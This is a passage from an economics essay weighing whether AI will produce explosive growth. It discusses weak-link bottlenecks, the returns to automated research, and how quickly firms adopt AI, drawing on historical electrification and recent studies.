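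AI has little effect on growth for decades only in the simulation where it continues the historical pattern, though people often cite this work as showing that result in general. In the other simulation, which has the same weak links, growth reaches the lower end of Amodei's range by about 2040. How fast machines improve at the tasks people still do matters at least as much as the existence of weak links. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

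### How strong the weak links are

Anyone who uses the CES formula has to choose a value for σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed that literature in 2022, favour a mean of 0.3, while other recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of the tasks that machines already do and also give machines some new tasks. The estimates capture both responses, but σ covers only the first, so it should be lower than the estimates.

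A second piece of evidence is the share of total income that firms pay for the use of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, this share would have risen as computing became cheaper. The data cover information-processing equipment, so they may miss some spending that has moved to software, but they are hard to reconcile with a high σ.

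The evidence that σ is below 1 is therefore fairly strong, but its exact value is very uncertain, and small differences in it greatly change total output when AI does nearly everything. If AI did 95% of the work infinitely well, the economy would become 3.6 times larger with σ at 0.3 and about 1,100 times larger with σ at 0.7. The estimates also come from periods in which relative prices changed by a few per cent a year, so they are much weaker evidence about a task that becomes a thousand times cheaper in three years.

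Firms can also redesign their work to avoid a bottleneck. Airlines put their timetables online and let people book their own flights, so they could do without most travel agents even though no machine could talk with customers as an agent did. A bakery with too few decorators could sell plainer cakes or print the decoration on sheets of sugar. Changes like these make a task less essential, but they take time, so σ is probably higher over 20 years than over two.

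Jones and Tonetti's model keeps a fixed list of tasks but allows any number of new procedures for doing them, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a tractor steered by satellite. A redesign then counts as an improvement in how well machines do the old task. This is a reasonable way to describe the past, but it assumes that redesign will continue at its historical pace. Firms will try much harder to get round a bottleneck when it accounts for 90% of their costs than when it accounts for 10%.

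Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which either a person or a machine does each task and a better machine never makes a person better at the same task. In practice, people often use AI to help them do a task. An electrician might photograph a fuse box, get a diagnosis from AI in seconds, and then do the repair by hand.

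Improvements to the weak links raise output much more than improvements elsewhere. Once AI does all cognitive work infinitely well, total output is proportional to the amount of other work done. Making people 20% more productive at the remaining tasks would then raise output by 20%, as much as the entire gain from infinite cognitive work at a σ of 0.3. However, the electrician's gain may be much smaller than it looks. If diagnosis takes 15 minutes of a two-hour job, instant diagnosis lets the electrician do only 14% more jobs, and the wiring becomes the weak link.

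### Whether AI can remove the weak links

Coey wrote in response to the January draft, which he considered a reasonable account of past growth but unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to be very different. One of his suggestions is to add digital workers to the model as a separate input. The amount of any task that gets done would then be

machine productivity × machines + human productivity × people + digital productivity × digital workers

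Firms could add digital workers as fast as they could build the computers to run them. This would reduce what he sees as the main drag on growth, the slow increase in human labour.

Digital workers would remove the weak links only if they were good at the tasks that remain. The model already includes ordinary machines, which firms can multiply and which can fully replace people at a task. These machines don't remove the weak links because they are bad at the remaining tasks, and even a billion digital workers who can't handle tools would fail at physical tasks for the same reason. But digital workers might soon do well at remaining tasks that need no body, such as negotiating a contract, which existing software does badly.

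Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, goes further and expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

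He believes that Jones's model would produce his growth rate if it used his assumptions, and he is probably right that they disagree mainly about robots. He also complains, fairly, that the data end between 2017 and 2023 and so contain almost no trace of modern AI. But his date rests partly on extending METR's trend, which comes mostly from software tasks, to physical work. He argues that robots now need mainly more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. Ordinary engineering can still take a long time. As Jones points out, self-driving cars are only now spreading, more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

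McCluskey also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. But he expects energy to be among the limits that remain, and the formula applies to energy as well as to electricians. If robots did all the work but new power stations took five years to build, growth would depend on how easily firms could make up for a shortage of electricity. Such limits should be less permanent than a shortage of electricians, though, because robots can build power stations.

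Coey's most promising suggestion is that real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas instead improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, including tasks that machines already do almost for free. Jones similarly argues that weak links are scarce and earn high returns, so anyone who automated them would become extremely rich.

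Companies have had this incentive for a long time, though. Childcare, nursing and building work have been expensive for decades, and the historical rate of automation already reflects how firms responded. Better incentives alone are unlikely to change the forecast much. AI would also have to make research on the hard-to-automate tasks more productive. Coey thinks it might, and adds that the model also omits AI research that improves AI itself. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

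In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia model an economy in which machines eventually overtake people at every task, even though each task remains essential. They assume that machines get better without limit as they accumulate data. Machines then improve at the next task in line fast enough for automation to keep spreading, which outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. But this result describes the long run, and the economy could take a very long time to get there.

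The simple version of Aghion and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how fast automation would have to proceed for explosive growth. With σ at 0.3, growth of 20% a year requires automating about 14% of the remaining human tasks every year and building machines fast enough to keep up. That rate of automation is roughly eight times what Jones and Tonetti measured for the past, and after ten years it would leave people doing about a quarter of the tasks they do now. Many AI researchers expect AI to advance at least that quickly in office work, but few have explained how it would do so on building sites and in hospitals.

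## Whether automated research can remove the limits

Automated research is the most plausible way for automation to speed up as much as explosive growth requires. Better AI could do more research, which would produce better AI and robots, which would then do still more research. For example, a robot hand that could fit boilers would remove a weak link that extra computing power alone would not.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces much of economists' disagreement to whether they assume AI helps produce new knowledge at all. Even if it does, the resulting feedback loop doesn't guarantee that growth will accelerate. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and growth in the leading economies has not sped up.

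### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with an equation like

ΔQ = q · R^λ · Q^φ

where Q is the level of technology, ΔQ is the amount by which it rises in a year, R is the amount of research and q is a constant. The growth rate of technology is ΔQ/Q.

The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling the number raises the rate by only 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

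The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if people have already found most of the easy ideas. With a fixed amount of research, technology's growth rate falls over time unless φ is at least 1, because each further 1% improvement is a bigger step than the last.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many researchers there are. If AI did all of it, R would also depend on Q, since a fixed number of computers running twice as efficiently could do twice as much research. Putting Q in place of R gives

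ΔQ = q · Q^(λ + φ)

Growth therefore fades if λ + φ is below 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The table shows what happens when φ is 0.2 and technology starts out growing at 10% a year.

| λ | λ + φ | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time taken | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 150 years | Fades |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 10% | 69 years | Holds steady |
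| 1.0 | 1.2 | 40% | 38 years | Accelerates, reaching infinity after 50 years |

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* expresses the same test in a form that is easier to compare with data. When the total research done so far doubles, how many times does technology double? In terms of the equation, the answer is

r = λ/(1 − φ)

which is 0.75, 1 and 1.25 in the three rows of the table. Automated research accelerates if r is above 1.

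Most growth models assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when automation vastly increases the number of researchers, because they can divide a problem into only so many useful parts. It still concludes that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, though perhaps later.

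### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. They found that it had fallen by a factor of 41 across the US economy since the 1930s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for decades only because companies kept hiring more researchers. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

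These results don't rule out an explosion in automated research. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. If better chips had run proportionately more automated chip designers, progress would have accelerated sharply until it hit physical limits. But for the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that r is only about a third.

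Estimates for AI software fall in between. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The margins of error are wide (0.4 to 3.6 in one study of image recognition), so the data can't establish whether automated software research would accelerate or fade.

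### Conditions for a singularity

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving, because the A in Y = AK keeps rising. In the second, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which happens if machines do all the research and φ is above zero.

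Partial automation can also be enough if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. Suppose machines do a fraction f of production tasks and a fraction h of research tasks, and that doubling the level of technology doubles output from the same machines and workers. With λ equal to 1, output becomes infinite in finite time if

h > (1 − f)(1 − φ)

If machines do 40% of production and φ is 0.5, they need to do only 30% of research. But Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy imply that φ is about −2, and then h would have to exceed 1.8, which is impossible. Even if machines did all the research, they would also have to do more than two thirds of production. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. (Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter admits an error in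 the published proof of this case and credits Trammell with a correct one.)

If σ is below 1, as the evidence on weak links suggests, the remaining human tasks limit research just as they limit production. Steady automation still helps. With σ at 0.3, automating 14% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 20% a year, provided that the computing power available for research grows at least as fast. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, technology would then grow by 20%/3, or about 7% a year. That rate is several times today's, but it is constant. Growth would become explosive only if automation sped up as technology improved.

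Aghion and colleagues also consider whether AI would find ideas more easily than people do. People spend years learning what others have discovered before they can add to it, and AI could avoid much of that delay. But if a field has few good ideas left, better searching helps less. Physical laws also limit some essential technologies. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits the share of heat they can turn into electricity.

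### Research fields that help one another

The idea production function treats technology as a single quantity, but progress in one field often helps another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors connected in this way.

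Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.8%. Steady growth would require 1%, so growth from software research alone fades. Suppose the same is true of chips, and that a 1% improvement in either field also raises yearly progress in the other by 0.3%. When both fields improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. These percentages form a matrix whose dominant eigenvalue, 1.1 in this example, measures how strongly the fields together amplify improvements. With more fields, growth likewise explodes if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

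The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. The two loops reinforce each other, so growth can explode even if neither is strong enough to cause this alone.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% is a modest requirement, since scientists in many fields already use AI to write code and search the literature. Automating all software research would be extremely difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The six years don't include the time needed to achieve the assumed automation.

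Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. If σ is 0.3, halving the share of research tasks left to people raises the maximum amount of research they can support about 2.7-fold. Growth can keep accelerating if each round of progress automates enough tasks to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar feedback loop, yet growth rises only slowly when they assume the historical pace of improvement. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks. The few tasks that still need humans barely slow research if AI keeps taking them over quickly, but they can hold it back for decades if progress on the last of them stalls.

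### Steps that AI cannot hurry

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, examines AI's effect on particular fields of research, from cancer treatment to software design. The effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

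For example, suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can do eight months of the work but not the other two. The table shows how much faster AI makes the project if the steps have to be done one after another.

| AI's speed at its tasks | Months of other work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 2 | 2.8 months | 3.6 times |
| 100 times human speed | 2 | 2.1 months | 4.8 times |
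| Infinitely fast | 2 | 2 months | 5 times |
| 10 times human speed | 1 | 1.9 months | 5.3 times |

Having AI take over one more month of work helps more than having it do the original eight months infinitely fast. Benjamin Jones calls the gain from more capable AI the "marginal returns to intelligence". In this example, that gain becomes very small once AI is fast at everything it can do.

The slowest steps in research are often experiments. Cells take time to grow, and doctors testing a cancer drug have to wait to see whether patients relapse. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would cut the total only from 12 years to eight. AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new medicines without shortening any trial.

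The gains also differ by field and stage of research. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts biology, which has plenty of data for AI to search, with physics, where the anomalies that could lead to new theories are rare. It finds that AI helps strongly with design, through tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and more subtly with deciding which questions to ask.

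AI could also shift research towards safer projects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, but helps their competitors too. A firm that makes a breakthrough then has less time to profit from it before a rival replaces it, so beyond a certain level of automation firms may choose more incremental work. The paper cites a study of scientific publications from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect on output.

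AI research also requires slow experiments, because researchers must train models to find out whether a new method works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers could propose far more experiments than those computers could run. They might choose better experiments, but existing studies don't settle how far good choices can make up for a shortage of computing power.

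Some improvements in algorithms help only when companies train larger models. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but with smaller and smaller gains.

### Faster AI progress without faster economic growth

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the stock of computers stayed fixed. His model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI system gains capability when it learns to design experiments, and efficiency when it writes the same code with half the computing power.

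AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers provide the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks.

To estimate the returns to research, Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency and capability with growth in the number of researchers. He measures growth in natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one doubling a year. His baseline estimates are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for researchers, which gives

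efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability, he estimates how fast better software shrinks the share of tasks left to people. That rate is 1.16 a year, and his σ is 0.61. Because a smaller human share lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, the formula also divides by 1 − σ:

capability returns = 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Progress accelerates only if both figures are above 1. The estimate for efficiency is barely above 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both figures were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

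The rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. If Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI performance came entirely from better software, the efficiency returns would be about 3 rather than 1.07. But part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, and Tadepalli's model holds hardware fixed.

His capability estimate looks too optimistic. He assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human research work. He applies this only above a certain task length, but if it held from 50 minutes upward, the time horizon's increase to 12 hours by early 2026 would have automated about 97% of the work that remained at 50 minutes. OpenAI's results are far below that. The 60% comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, not from a record of how AI researchers spend their time.

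Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and conclude that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Historically, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raised the index by about 6.5 points. If r is 1, a 6.5-point gain must also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point, for progress to sustain itself.

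Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to only 9% for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, since it relies on the engineers' own impressions. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might do little for GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. For example, AI could become vastly better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at running a hospital ward.

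Progress in algorithms could also come in spurts. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double its speed. Automated researchers might exhaust many such improvements quickly and then have to wait for larger computers or new ideas.

Narrow progress could become broad if automated researchers discovered, for example, how to make models learn a job from a few examples, as people do. That would help with the work where current AI is weakest. Tadepalli's model can't show whether this would raise economic growth, because it covers only AI research.

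### From a proof or a protein to a product

AI's proofs of famous open problems show that it can do research at the highest level in mathematics, where it can check its own work and needs no laboratory. Mathematics has almost none of the slow steps in Benjamin Jones's framework, so one would expect automated research to progress fastest there. A similar advance in drug development or robotics would be much stronger evidence of an economic explosion.

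A proof seldom changes what firms can make, because engineers often don't wait for one. Much of the internet's encryption relies on factoring very large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved. The methods in a proof may lead to useful inventions later, but confirming what people already believed adds little to output. A faster algorithm can be worth much more, since programmers can start using it within days.

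Proteins take longer to put to use. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington described a computer-designed protein particle that assembles itself from 120 pieces. In 2020 they attached part of the coronavirus's spike protein to it to make a vaccine. The South Korean company SK bioscience tested the vaccine in people, including a final trial with about 4,000 adults, and South Korea approved it in June 2022 as SKYCovione.

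Getting from the particle to an approved product took six years, including about two years of work on the vaccine itself, despite the urgency of the pandemic. Instant protein design would have removed only a small part of those two years, because the developers still had to manufacture doses, recruit volunteers and measure their immune responses. SK bioscience then stopped production within months because of low demand. Most South Koreans had already received other vaccines, so a scientifically successful design added almost nothing to national output.

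The particle did make later work faster, since the researchers could adapt an existing design when the pandemic began. AlphaFold2 has helped in a similar way. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that AlphaFold2's release increased basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structures were already known. A large library of AI-designed proteins could therefore speed up many future projects, even if few of the designs became products.

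## How AI spreads through firms and sectors

New products raise national output only when people use them, so growth depends on how quickly people adopt them as well as how good they are. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, sectors and countries diffusion. Suppose a set of AI systems would make the economy 50% larger once every firm used them well. If firms took 30 years to get there, AI would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth over that period. It would add 4.1 points a year if they took ten years, and 8.4 points if they took five.

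The best-studied example is the electrification of American factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo, and people now extend the comparison to AI.

### Electric motors in old factories

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another layout would have suited the work better.

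Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys and belts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work didn't change.

Later, many factories adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The largest gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and made the shafts and belts unnecessary. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Managers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

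The table shows how long these gains took to appear. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the 20 years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. According to David and Wright, manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so a few successful inventions can't explain the acceleration.

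The main reason for the delay was that factories built for steam still worked, and few owners could profit from replacing them early. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s. Electricity also remained expensive until large power stations and regional networks spread. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

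Changes in the labour market also contributed to the boom. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had strong reasons to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the size of the boom to these changes coinciding with electrification.

David also points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. To see why, suppose a new method halves costs and accounts for a share D of production. If the old method costs 1 per unit, the average cost is

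1 − D/2

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. If D follows this pattern and takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the new method adds about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth when D is 5%. The effect peaks at 3.8 points when D reaches 59%. Weak productivity growth early on is therefore compatible with a very large eventual gain.

More recent research suggests that individual factories benefited from electricity much sooner than the national figures imply. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. They also changed their mix of equipment and workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. *Gains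 from factory electrification* (Damron) likewise finds that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified became more productive relative to those that didn't.

If factories were slow to electrify mainly because they lacked cheap power, a technology like AI that is already cheap and available everywhere could spread much faster than electricity did. Cheap AI would help less if the delay came mostly from old buildings and habits. Both causes were probably important, but the results near hydroelectric plants show that reorganisation didn't have to take 40 years.

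### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. David replied that computers were still at an early stage of adoption. They provided about 0.6% of the services of US business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. By his comparison, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the twentieth century.

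Many firms also used computers much as early factory owners had used motors. They put general-purpose machines on everyone's desks without changing how departments worked together. A letter that a secretary had once typed now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and technical support. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Productivity growth rose in the late 1990s but slowed again within a decade.

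*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains these delays partly by how statisticians measure output. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must train staff, redesign procedures and develop new products. These investments can be as valuable as machinery, but national accounts miss many of them.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. For two years, ten employees stop their usual work to organise the firm's records, train colleagues and redesign its procedures around AI. In the third year they return to their usual work, and the firm produces 112 units.

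| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the accounts | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Investment the accounts miss | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Normal return on that investment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | About 108 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% at first because the accounts leave out the new procedures that the ten employees are creating. Later it rises too much because the accounts include the return on those procedures but not the cost of creating them. On a graph, the measurement error falls below zero and then rises above it in a rough J shape.

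Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that it has also built up about $2 million of skills, software and procedures. They calculate that true US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official figures understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period. An error of that size would matter a great deal when productivity is growing by 1% a year, but it would be too small to hide economic growth of 20% a year.

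Stock prices are an imperfect guide to hidden investment, since they also rise when investors are too optimistic or a company gains a monopoly. We can't use the J-curve to predict whether a disappointing technology will eventually succeed, because one that never becomes useful also comes with low productivity at first. David himself warned that firms can spend heavily on approaches they later abandon.

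### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

Baily and colleagues tested whether generative AI looks more like the light bulb or the dynamo, and added a third possibility, the microscope, which stands for inventions that make research more productive. Like the dynamo, these inventions can affect growth for a long time.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and an invention that helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work better, like the microscope. They are more cautious about timing, because firms have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

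Their classification is persuasive, especially now that AI is proving major theorems. But it concerns how long AI will keep raising growth once firms use it, and is little help in predicting how soon they will start.

### Using AI once and using it all day

Surveys of firms show that AI is spreading quickly but unevenly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The share was 55% among firms with at least 250 employees and 17% among those with fewer than 50. Across countries, the share ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Adoption also varies by industry. In 2024, about 49% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 6% of construction firms.

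These figures count a company that occasionally translates an email with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Estimating the effect on output requires knowing how much of the work involves AI. In August 2025, economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 37% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, but for only 5.7% of all working hours. The average user therefore spent about 15% of their working hours using it.

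If AI made the 37% of workers who use it 25% more productive during the 15% of their hours they spend using it, total output would rise by about 1.4%. Giving the other 63% of workers access would raise the gain to 3.9% if they used it as much as current users. If instead the original 37% used AI for 60% of their hours, the gain would be 5.6%. Use has almost certainly grown since 2025, as agents have become able to work for hours without help. Surveys of how people spend their time don't count the hours agents work, so they will become a poorer guide to intensive use.

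### The cost of checking AI's work

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the need to check AI's output is a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. A spreadsheet adds numbers correctly, and an article found online contains the same information as the library copy. AI produces the analysis or the article itself and can make plausible errors, so an expert must check the result, which uses up part of the time saved. Frey calls this the "verification tax".

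Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to research and write a court filing without AI. If AI produces a draft almost instantly but the lawyer needs four hours to check it, the lawyer can complete only 50% more filings in the same time. In spring 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, submitted an emergency motion with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

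Frey supports his argument with two experiments. In the first, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive on average, and helped novices most. In the second, AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower on software they knew well, because they spent so much time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. The second experiment took place in early 2025 with much weaker models than today's, so it is poor evidence about programming in late 2026.

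Frey also makes the computer revolution sound easier than it was. Firms spent decades on the extra work that David describes, even though computers did arithmetic perfectly. Human work needs checking too. A senior lawyer has to review a junior colleague's draft, so some of the four hours in the example would have been necessary without AI. A simple database search can catch an invented citation, although it can't establish whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument.

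The verification tax will fall as AI becomes more reliable, but at different times in different kinds of work. Suppose a check costs $50 and always finds any error. If an error in a marketing email would cost $200, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 25%. For a court filing in which an error would cost $100,000, that threshold drops to 0.05%. A firm could therefore let a model send marketing emails unchecked long before it stopped checking the same model's court filings.

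Frey also warns that if firms use AI instead of hiring junior lawyers and analysts, they may eventually lack experienced people to check its output. He recommends audit trails, clear standards for checking, and records of where claims came from. One federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text written by AI.

### What slows adoption in different sectors

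Software development has few of these obstacles. Programmers can test code automatically, undo most changes and release a new version the same day. They need no licence, and their work is already on a computer. But mistakes in hospital software can do serious harm, so adoption varies within the industry.

Licensing is a major obstacle to the spread of AI in law. Most US states allow only qualified lawyers to give legal advice, which protects people from bad advice but also limits the competition lawyers face. A company may therefore be unable to sell AI legal advice directly to the public, however good it is. Lawyers can use AI to work faster, but clients still have to hire a lawyer.

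Health care has problems with both data and liability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor often suspected an infection. Modern AI is far more capable, but hospitals still need to test a system on their own patients and decide who is responsible if it makes a mistake.

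Most construction work is physical, and building sites lack the fixed layout that helps robots in factories. AI can check drawings, estimate costs and plan deliveries, but until robots improve, even a building firm that uses AI for all its office work will save only a modest part of the cost of a house.

Schools show how much established habits can matter even when the technology is cheap and available. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned some grades to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, during daily lessons for students who had fallen behind. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers.

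In all, 96% of students tried the tutor, which would usually count as successful adoption. But the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Students in the programme learned slightly more mathematics over a school year, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But the gains were about what other research would predict from practising on Khan Academy without AI. The control group used neither Khan Academy nor its AI tutor, Khanmigo,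 so the experiment can't isolate Khanmigo's effect.

Other schools have had similar difficulties. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that students were supposed to use for an hour a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it as a tutor.

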